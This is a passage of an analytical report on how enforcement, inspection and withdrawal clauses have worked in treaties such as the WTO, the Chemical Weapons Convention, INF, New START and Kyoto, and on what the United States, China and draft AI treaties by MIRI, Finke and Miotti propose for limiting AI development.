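The snapback reimposed sanctions on Iran automatically, but governments still had to enforce them. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association foresaw this problem in *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back*, a Just Security interview published before the sanctions returned. She noted that the Security Council has little power over governments that do not apply its sanctions. Russia had a particular reason to object, because the restored rules banned Iran from supplying it with drones. Davenport also expected the economic effect to be small, because American sanctions had already ended most of the trade that the deal allowed.

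A penalty under one agreement can endanger a more important one. Iranian officials warned that the snapback penalty could lead Iran to leave the NPT, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025).

### Trade rulings that the loser cannot block

The WTO applied the same reversal to its members, including the strongest. Under the earlier trade system, a ruling took effect only if every party accepted it, so the loser could block it. Bond explains in *The commitment/flexibility tradeoff in trade agreements* that since 1995 a ruling has taken effect unless every party, including the winner, rejects it.

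The same rule governs retaliation. If the losing country keeps the offending measure, the winning country can raise tariffs on its goods, up to a value that arbitrators can set to match the harm. The system is highly automatic, but the penalty is limited. It does not cover past harm, and the losing country may put up with the retaliation. Retaliation by a small country also does little damage to a large one. Any member can leave the WTO with six months' notice.

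The threat of retaliation worked against the United States at least once. In 2002 President Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 percent on steel under the safeguards clause. The WTO's Appellate Body, a standing panel of seven judges, ruled against the tariffs in November 2003. The European Union was ready to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports, and Bush lifted the tariffs within a month. He said they had served their purpose, and American firms that bought steel also wanted them gone, so the ruling may not have been the only reason.

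That case was one of several that made safeguards hard to use. The Appellate Body required governments to show that a surge in imports resulted from unforeseen developments, a condition that appears in the 1947 trade agreement but not in the later safeguards agreement. Governments also had to separate harm caused by imports from harm caused by other factors, such as falling demand, and few safeguards survived a challenge.

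Bond argues that the rulings mattered most for the largest economies. The United States, the European Union and Japan have low tariff caps and already charge tariffs at or near them, so they depend on the escape clause more than small countries do. The rulings therefore took flexibility away from the members best able to damage the system. Bond concludes that a weaker escape clause made cooperation among the major traders harder to sustain.

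This fits the models of escape clauses, in which a government that finds the legal exit too demanding will break the treaty instead. But the United States had grievances beyond safeguards. It also lost many cases over antidumping duties, and it complained most bitterly about rulings against "zeroing", a calculation method that exaggerated dumping by ignoring sales at higher prices.

### How the United States escaped the trade court

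The WTO's designers took away the loser's power to block a ruling, but they left the appointment of judges to consensus. The United States used this gap by refusing to agree to new appointments as judges' terms ran out until, in December 2019, the Appellate Body had too few members to hear new appeals. A government that loses a case can now keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that the Appellate Body cannot hear. Russia and China later used a similar gap in the Iran sanctions when they refused to approve the experts.

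On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the court's vacancies, and the United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States argues that the judges created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to. It says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019, and it rejects the argument that the court should operate normally while members discuss reform. Those discussions have been slow, and Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that a two-day meeting of the WTO's main governing council produced no concrete decisions on reform.

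The United States also relies on the security exception, which lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in wartime or another international emergency. Washington says those words leave the decision entirely to the member. In 2019, in a case Ukraine brought against Russia, a WTO panel held instead that judges could check whether an emergency existed. In December 2022 other panels rejected the American defence of the 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States appealed to the appeals court, which had no judges, and kept the tariffs.

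Some of the WTO's dispute system still works. In November 2026, Brazil asked for a panel on new American duties of 25 and 12.5 percent. The United States objected, but it can do that only once, and a second request will succeed unless every member opposes it. Some members, including China and the European Union but not the United States, have also set up an interim arrangement for appeals by arbitration. China has therefore accepted binding trade appeals that the United States now rejects, although China can leave the arrangement.

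The WTO is the best evidence that a superpower will accept automatic enforcement and may later find a way to stop it. The United States pushed for binding rulings because it expected to win cases against others. It won many, but it was also the most frequent defendant. A government may support automatic penalties when it is thinking mostly about other countries' violations.

### Inspections that a president can refuse

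A state with something to hide may fear inspection as much as a penalty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and gives its members an unusually strong right to check on each other. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, whether or not that state has declared it.

The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's 41-member Executive Council, or 31 members, vote to stop it within 12 hours. The inspected state cannot refuse, but it can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by covering equipment, logging off computers and negotiating over which rooms the inspectors enter. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way.

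The United States accepted these terms, but its 1998 law implementing the convention lets the president deny an inspection of any American facility if the inspection may threaten national security interests. The law also prohibits sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad. Refusing an inspection would be legal under American law but would still break the treaty. Other governments could easily follow the American example.

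Nobody knows whether a president would use this power, because no member had requested a challenge inspection by 2025. Governments may fear that a fruitless search would embarrass them, that the accused state would demand an inspection in return, or that an inspection would reveal how they got their information. The right to request one may still deter cheating, but until someone uses it there is no evidence that a major power would let inspectors in.

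Routine inspections have a better record. Inspectors monitored the destruction of the declared American and Russian stockpiles for years. Both countries missed the treaty's final deadline of April 2012, and the other members asked for more reports and visits but imposed no penalty. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The members' response resembles how the Montreal Protocol's members handled Russia's late phase-out of CFCs, and it gives some support to those who prefer managing breaches to punishing them. However, both powers wanted to get rid of the weapons, so it was safe to be patient with them.

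Some nuclear inspection agreements contain a more explicit exclusion. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which countries sign in addition to their basic inspection agreements, gives inspectors more information and wider access. The American version, in force since 2009, excludes access to activities of direct national security significance, and the United States decides which activities qualify. China's version is narrower still and deals mainly with its nuclear trade with other countries. States without nuclear weapons get no national security exclusion, though they can protect commercial secrets and other sensitive information.

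The exclusion does less harm than it seems to, because the NPT allows the United States to have nuclear weapons and inspectors have no secret bomb programme to look for. Washington joined mainly to show other countries that it would accept some of the same burdens. The same exclusion could make inspections useless in an agreement that limited the United States itself, because inspectors could not see the most important military work.

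The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, opened military sites to each other. The INF treaty allowed each side to station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. Under New START, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year at bases with nuclear forces, and together they carried out more than 300. These visits were reciprocal, limited to agreed types of site, and carried out only by the other party's inspectors. The United States and Russia seem to have objected more to open-ended searches than to intrusion itself.

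### The supreme-interests clause in use

Arms control treaties rarely contain penalties, and their main protection is the right to leave. The INF treaty had a typical exit clause, which let each side withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The withdrawing side had to name the events and give six months' notice, which the other side could use to prepare. As under the NPT, each state judged the events for itself, so the clause restrained a government only through delay and publicity.

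The United States used this kind of clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had restricted defences against long-range missiles since 1972. It gave notice in December 2001, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states, and left six months later. Russia called the decision a mistake but did not dispute its legality. The day after the exit, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty banning land-based missiles with multiple warheads, which had never taken effect. Each side lost a restriction on the other, but they had signed a new nuclear arms treaty only weeks before.

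The United States left the INF treaty in response to an alleged Russian violation. It had accused Russia since 2014 of developing a cruise missile with a prohibited range, which Russia denied. In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave notice of withdrawal. It left on 2 August and later that month tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned. Many in Washington also wanted to be free to match China, which had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of this type. A government can therefore use an exit clause both to respond to cheating by a member and to free itself to match a rival outside the treaty, without having to say which motive matters more.

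North Korea shows that the clause can do little to stop a weaker state that is determined to get a nuclear weapon. It gave notice of leaving the NPT in March 1993, after the IAEA demanded access to two suspected sites, and suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving at once, arguing that only one day of the three-month notice period remained. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. After North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions by an ordinary vote that China and Russia supported. Russia ended the monitoring of those sanctions with a veto in 2024.

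| Exit | Notice required | What the state gave as its reason | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, ABM Treaty | Six months | Missile threats from terrorists and hostile states | Russia abandoned START II, but arms talks continued |
| United States, INF treaty | Six months | Russian violation | Both sides lost the limits |
| North Korea, NPT | Three months | American hostility and biased inspectors | A nuclear test after three years; sanctions by vote |

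New START ended without either side using its exit clause. In February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the text did not allow, but said it would keep to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. The United States called the suspension invalid but responded only by withholding some of its own data and access. The breach gave Russia something close to an escape clause, because Russia stopped the inspections, kept the main limit on American forces, and faced few consequences. The treaty had already received its one permitted extension, and it expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

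### Kyoto's penalty and the move to Paris

The Kyoto Protocol set emission limits for most developed countries for 2008 to 2012, and its members later added penalties that looked strict. A committee of experts would decide whether a country had exceeded its limit. If it had, its allowance for the next period would fall by 1.3 times the excess, without any vote by governments. The country would also lose the right to sell emission allowances and have to submit a plan for returning to compliance.

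The penalty had two weaknesses. First, it worked only if the country had a limit in the next period, and each country had to agree to its limit. A government expecting a deduction could ask for a higher limit to offset it, or refuse any limit. Second, Kyoto's members had adopted the penalty by a decision at a meeting, although the treaty required an amendment for any legally binding consequence.

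The committee did act against some countries, including Greece, which it barred from emissions trading for several months in 2008 because of flaws in the country's system for measuring emissions. But it had no power over the United States, which did not join. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or set limits for developed countries without new commitments from developing ones. President Bush rejected Kyoto in March 2001, months before governments agreed on the details of the penalty. The size of the required emissions cuts and the exemption of China and other competitors therefore explain the American absence better than fear of punishment does.

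Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol is a clearer case of a state leaving as a penalty approached. Canada had promised to cut emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but its emissions were well above that target when it gave notice in December 2011. The environment minister said that staying would mean spending about C$14 billion on allowances from abroad. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the first period ended, so Canada never faced a ruling on its emissions. Japan and Russia stayed in the treaty but refused limits for the second period, so a penalty applied to those limits would have had no effect on them. Canada's government had long opposed the treaty and might have left even without the threat of a penalty.

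The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped both the negotiated limits and the penalty. Each country sets its own target and must submit a new one every five years, but has no legal duty to achieve it. Under the agreement's text, a committee reviews problems in a "non-punitive" way. In the final hours of negotiations, the American delegation insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in a sentence about developed countries' targets, because a binding target might have required Senate approval. The United States and China joined it together in September 2016.

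Participation rose to nearly every country in the world, but the United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. A government that rejects a treaty's purpose may leave even if the treaty has no penalties. Weak enforcement may have made it easier for a willing president to join, but it did not bind the next president to stay.

### Patterns across the cases

| Agreement | What was automatic | What major powers kept | What happened in use |
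| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN Charter | Nothing against a permanent member | A veto over sanctions and force | No sanctions on any permanent member |
| Iran snapback | The return of UN sanctions on Iran | Control over the committee and experts; no effective penalty for ignoring the sanctions | Sanctions returned, but Russia and China do not recognise them |
| WTO | Rulings and the right to retaliate | Consensus on judges; the security exception; exit | The United States obeyed some rulings, then disabled appeals |
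| Chemical Weapons Convention | Challenge inspections, unless three quarters of the council object | Protection of secrets; a US law that lets the president refuse | No challenge inspection by 2025 |
| US Additional Protocol | Access to declared civilian activities | An exclusion for national security | Little to find in a state that may have nuclear weapons |
| ABM and INF treaties | Nothing | Exit with six months' notice | The United States left both |
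| New START | A fixed end date | Exit with three months' notice | Russia suspended it without a legal basis; it expired in 2026 |
| Kyoto Protocol | A deduction from the next allowance | Refusal to join; exit; consent to the next limit | The United States stayed out and Canada left |
| Paris Agreement | The duty to submit targets | Self-chosen targets; exit | The United States left twice |

Several of these agreements made penalties or inspections the default. In the Iran deal and the WTO, major powers later stopped enforcement by refusing to appoint the people who carried it out. If an agreement makes penalties automatic but requires consensus to appoint its inspectors or judges, any member can still block enforcement. Drafters could prevent this by letting officials stay in office until someone replaces them, though a power that notices the change may ask for another way to avoid enforcement.

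These cases are well known partly because a major power resisted or left, so they are not a random sample. Treaties that work without such conflict get less attention, and talks that failed because a power refused automatic penalties are missing. By Downs and colleagues' reasoning, governments also chose these commitments knowing roughly how hard they would be to keep. France is one counterexample. It is a permanent member of the Security Council with nuclear weapons, yet it has paid fines imposed by the European Union's Court of Justice, whose judgments it cannot veto. It accepted that court as part of a much larger bargain over trade, money and political influence, and no agreement with the United States, China or Russia has offered anything comparable.

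## What the AI powers have agreed to and refused so far

The United States and China both accepted automatic trade penalties when they joined the WTO, but neither has accepted an international penalty for how it develops AI. The United States has signed one treaty on AI, a Council of Europe convention that contains no penalties. Since May 2026 the two countries have also agreed on a dialogue and an emergency channel, but these don't limit what either country may build.

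### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. In May 2024 it adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The EU and eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, joined the negotiations, but China and India did not. Parties must keep AI systems consistent with human rights and democratic processes, assess the risks the systems create, and give people a remedy when a system violates their rights.

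Negotiators argued hardest over private companies. The EU wanted the treaty to cover them, while the United States wanted it to cover only public bodies unless a party chose to go further. Under the compromise in Article 3, the treaty's duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. A party must also "address" the risks from other companies, either by applying the treaty's duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice when it joins and can change it later. The United States could therefore ratify the treaty without applying these duties to OpenAI or Anthropic, except when they act for public authorities. This option resembles the war crimes opt-out in the Rome Statute, but it never expires, and a party that uses it still has a loosely defined duty to address the risks.

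Parties do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law. The treaty excludes national defence entirely, along with most research on unreleased systems. It therefore hardly affects the training of new frontier models, the activity that most proposals to limit AI would restrict.

The treaty's follow-up is weak, with no inspectors or court. Each party sets up its own domestic oversight, reports within two years of joining and periodically after that, and meets the others in a conference. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose, and can leave with about three months' notice.

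The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed the treaty on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025. The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. By mid-2025 it had more than a dozen signatories but no ratifications.

The choice over companies and the security exclusion probably helped persuade the United States to sign. But the main dispute was about what the treaty would cover, so the signature is weak evidence of whether the United States would have accepted a penalty. The United States signed in the last months of the Biden administration, and signing committed it only to refrain from defeating the treaty's purpose.

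### Three summits between the United States and China

The United States and China held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 but reached no agreement. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw AI talks partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, whereas the United States treated them as a specialised channel for managing security risks. Presidents Trump and Xi revived the talks in 2026.

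| Summit | What the governments announced about AI | What they left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing, May 2026 | They would hold talks | Agenda and date |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | Which incidents count, what each side reports and how soon |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | By the American account, no major military operation without a human involved | What counts as major, and how either side could check |

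The Chinese government's website, gov.cn, reported the May agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' September statements, which match almost word for word except for the name of the talks. Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use this term. The Chinese statement still called the talks the AI Dialogue.

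The next exchange was due by November. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would advance the dialogue and expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he instead highlighted the understanding on military AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but the account contains no pledge about military operations. In these reports, neither Bessent nor Xinhua mentioned a separate session of the dialogue or any rules for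 the incident channel.

The military understanding goes further than a 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work. It also probably requires little change from either army, since few commanders would want software to start a major operation without them. Its depth, as Downs and colleagues measure it, may therefore be close to zero.

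None of the three summits produced a limit on the size or capability of models, a right of inspection or a penalty. The two governments announced political commitments rather than a treaty, so either can stop talking whenever it likes and neither needs an escape clause.

They were just as cautious about nuclear weapons. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and President Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

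The United States tightened its export controls on AI chips three days before Trump met Xi. The new restrictions also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China has no agreed way to get the controls lifted by complying with an AI agreement, so they are not a penalty for breaking one.

### What the incident channel would need

A government that reports an accident at one of its AI laboratories may reveal how advanced its models are and how poorly it controls them. It therefore has a strong reason not to report accidents if it can decide for itself what counts as an incident.

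*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, described what the November talks might settle. The two sides would first define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control. They would then agree which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what to do if one side failed to report. The article cited people close to the Chinese negotiators, so it hints at official thinking but is not a statement of policy. It is still the closest either side has publicly come to suggesting a consequence for breaking an AI commitment.

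Such a consequence would be hard to apply because the other government would first have to discover the incident. And a channel is useful only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, although the two militaries already had a hotline.

### What each government says about international control

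In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". But the day before, Trump had proposed using AI to help verify compliance with an existing treaty, the ban on biological weapons.

Trump's later remarks varied more. The Straits Times reports that in September 2026 he agreed to the incident channel but was reluctant to add other guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In early November he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that on 19 November, the day he met Xi, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of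 robust regulation", though he also said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management.

These statements rule out a world regulator more clearly than they rule out a deal with China. Kratsios objected to control by international bodies, and a bilateral agreement need not create such a body. A verified limit on both countries could also, at least in principle, meet a condition about not falling behind China.

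China speaks more favourably of international governance. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, calls for common standards, shared work on risk testing and help for developing countries. At the same time, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. A journalist quoted in Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) described such an organisation as recently established, and asked whether China had moved towards the narrower American approach by accepting the incident channel. The foreign ministry spokesman replied that the UN should remain the main channel and that China would also keep talking to the United States.

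China also objects to clubs that leave it out. After the United States signed an AI supply chain agreement with nine countries, a Chinese spokeswoman said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed groups (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed its own AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July.

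China's support for the UN does not commit it to strong enforcement. Its 2025 plan lists respect for sovereignty among its principles and proposes no penalties, and China could veto any Security Council sanctions against itself. It could also cite sovereignty to refuse foreign inspectors in its data centres. The two powers therefore disagree about who should take part in negotiations, but much less about whether anyone should be able to punish them.

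In the summer of 2026, the UN convened all 193 members in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with a report from a new scientific panel (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). The dialogue gives governments a place to talk but cannot impose duties on them.

The other major players have taken different routes:

- The EU has binding rules of its own. Under its AI Act it can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The penalties fall mainly on companies, and the act excludes military and national security uses.
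- The United Kingdom signed the Council of Europe convention, but in February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign a non-binding declaration at the Paris AI summit. It said the text lacked clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.
- India signed the Paris declaration, as China did. At home it has preferred voluntary guidelines to a new AI law, and abroad it has stressed developing countries' access to the technology.

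### Modest talks, pressure or a first step

Some analysts think the talks should stay technical for now. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can test models, define thresholds and authorise action. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful, saying in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the emphasis on working-level contacts could make stability less dependent on the two leaders. Both views imply that officials should learn to define and report an incident before anyone negotiates a penalty for hiding one.

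Others want the United States to use its strength first. A Heritage Foundation (2026) brief published before the Washington summit urged the administration to get China to carry out earlier commitments and to avoid strategic concessions. Bessent made the related argument about AI that American laboratories' technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On this view, a limit binding both countries would give away an American advantage.

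That advantage may not last. Bessent said China had ordered few of the H200 chips it may still buy from Nvidia, because it is trying to build its own. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If so, the United States has time to wait, but Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times expect further controls to speed up their country's self-sufficiency. A government has little reason to accept permanent limits while it is behind if it expects to catch up, or to offer them if it expects to stay ahead.

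A third group wants the talks to lead to binding limits. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures, including Nobel laureates and AI scientists, called on governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. The incident channel could help, because shared definitions of dangerous events would be useful in any treaty restricting them. But in arms control, communication does not necessarily lead to limits, and nothing the two leaders announced in 2026 commits them to negotiate any. The technical reading fits the record best so far, mainly because it involves the fewest predictions.

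### What a serious incident could change

Governments can reverse such positions quickly. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, the United States and China both declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI that affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. Nine months later, according to Bessent, their leaders agreed on human involvement in major military operations. They may have preferred a private understanding to a text with dozens of other signatories, but refusing one agreement evidently did not keep them from reaching another on a similar subject.

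A public refusal is also partly a bargaining position, because a government that expects to negotiate limits later has no reason to announce now which penalties it would accept. Officials are also weighing the disadvantages of restraint against a danger that many of them consider speculative, and a serious incident would change that comparison.

Nuclear history has a close parallel. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public until Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. By September, governments had adopted a treaty requiring states to report accidents that could spread radiation across borders, and both the Soviet Union and the United States signed it. It took effect the next month. States agreed so fast partly because the treaty required little of them. It has no penalties, reporting weapons accidents is voluntary, and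 states can opt out of binding dispute settlement.

The bombing of Hiroshima, a larger shock, did not produce agreement on enforcement. Less than a year later, in 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, with punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto or to accept inspections while the United States still had its bombs. It is hardly surprising that the United States proposed automatic penalties, since only it had a bomb at the time and other countries would have had to stop short of building one.

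The effect of an AI incident would depend largely on what kind it was. If a company lost control of a model and the damage spread to both countries, each government could see the other's laboratories as a danger and want them inspected. An attack that one country blamed on the other's AI could instead strengthen the case for racing ahead, much as the attacks of September 2001 strengthened the American case for leaving the ABM Treaty. Even after a shared accident, the two governments might disagree about its cause for months, particularly if only one had access to the model's records.

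## Enforcement and exit terms in draft AI agreements

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has published a draft treaty to limit AI development, so the drafts that specify penalties and exit terms come from researchers and campaigners. The most detailed is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles, with a commentary on each.

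### Training limits and a council of two

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. Parties would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. People could keep using existing models. This would be a deep commitment, because by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit.

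Parties would also have 120 days to move every large cluster of AI chips into declared, monitored sites. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s need about a week for a training run of 10²² FLOP, so a secret run at the 10²⁴ limit would take them almost two years. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three a year. After three years at that rate, a run at the limit could achieve what takes 27 times as much computation today.

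An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could act only with the consent of both. A party accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the Council then found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls protective actions.

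Each power could therefore block a finding against itself or a challenge inspection on its territory, because both need the Council's consent. Scher and colleagues took challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its default, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it. This makes their version weaker against the two states it is most important to restrain.

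### Protective actions

Article XII would let any party act alone, without the Council's approval, if it had credible evidence that someone was developing superintelligence in breach of the limits. It could sabotage computers, seize chips or attack a data centre. It would have to try sanctions and similar measures first unless time was short, keep the action proportionate, explain it publicly and stop once the threat ended. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the action afterwards, but a Council member that had carried it out could block any criticism.

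Enforcement would not require much evidence of intent. Under Article II, parties would presume that unauthorised training above the limits was an attempt to build superintelligence, so one oversized run by a careless company might be enough. Enforcement in this draft is very severe but far from automatic, since nothing happens to an offender until the Council agrees or some party decides to act.

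Scher and colleagues base Article XII on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. That right applies when an armed attack occurs, and many governments deny that it covers a danger still developing. Members could perhaps consent in advance to strikes on their own territory, but a state that never joined has not consented, and the Charter overrides other treaties. The precedents in the commentary include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025. Unlike Iran at the time of those attacks, the United States and China have nuclear weapons, and either would probably treat an attack on its data centres as an act of war whatever it had signed.

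### Leaving the agreement without the chips

Article XV lets a party withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. This is the usual arms control wording, but during those 12 months the party must also transfer its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to a place the Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, other states can still take protective actions against it.

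A state could thus leave the agreement but could not lawfully keep the capability. It would have less AI than the members, who may keep large clusters for running existing models. The exit clause therefore also acts as an unusually severe measure against non-parties.

Scher and colleagues argue that if one country left the agreement to race for superintelligence, others might follow. They cite North Korea, which left the NPT and kept building weapons despite UN sanctions, and admit they found no close precedent for making a departing state dismantle so much. They also describe stronger safeguards they left out of the text, such as giving each power switches that could permanently disable the other's chips, or moving important data centres to third countries that could confiscate them.

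The clause is weak because it relies on the cooperation of a government that has just decided its supreme interests require it to leave. If that government kept its chips, the others would again have to choose between sanctions and force. The clause may also deter states from joining, because exit terms attract cautious governments by serving as insurance, and this one provides very little.

The drafters do not expect anyone to sign the agreement soon. They write that the political will does not yet exist and that, as of mid-2025, neither power was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the draft, however, says that political will often appears suddenly, for instance after a crisis or near miss.

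### A shorter agreement with an easier exit

Finke starts by asking how limits should end. He surveyed eight earlier regimes: START, the Washington Naval Treaty, the NPT, the nuclear weapons ban, the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly deal with a single state that wants to leave early.

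Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing an AI limit by four criteria, in order of importance:

1. Accuracy, or whether the condition is met only when the danger has really fallen
2. Preservation of sovereignty
3. Verifiability
4. Precedent

Sovereignty ranks second because governments are likely to change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, and a state that feels trapped may cheat. Finke assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips, so little except reputation would stop a state from cheating. For this ranking, he also assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If they feared it less, he would expect them to give more weight to sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

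His proposed agreement would last five years. A new organisation would spend that time working out when development could safely resume, and the parties would have to accept its conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. Deadlock therefore favours the state that wants to resume development, whereas under the MIRI draft it favours the state that wants to keep the limits.

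Finke also wants a supreme-interests clause with four months' notice, based on how long data centres take to build. He imagines that a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a site for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice at once would be free to respond by the time the site was ready. This notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in Koremenos and Nau's data.

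A member that fears being overtaken by an outsider wants a short notice period, such as Finke's four months, but the members who stay want a longer one, such as MIRI's 12 months, so that they have time to react to the departure.

If no one outside the agreement could build frontier AI, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, but this is a poor argument for locking states in, because that treaty let any party end it with two years' notice after an initial term, and Japan did so.

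### Other drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same 10²⁴ limit two years before MIRI did, but with much weaker enforcement. Members would settle disputes by negotiation and report suspected offenders to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes. They would negotiate the creation of an enforcement agency later. The treaty would take effect once any two states had ratified it, so it could bind two countries with no frontier AI while the leading countries kept developing it.

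| Term | Miotti (2023) | Scher and colleagues (2025) | Finke (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit | 10²⁴ FLOP, including a ban on using larger existing models | 10²⁴ FLOP for new models, 10²³ for further training of old ones | A computing limit, with no figure |
| Response to a breach | Negotiation; reports to the Security Council | Council measures by consensus; protective actions by any party | Mainly damage to reputation |
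| Duration | No fixed end; yearly review | Unlimited; review every three years | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Notice of withdrawal | Six months | Twelve months | Four months |
| Extra condition for leaving | A statement of reasons | Loss of large chip clusters and chip-making equipment | None |

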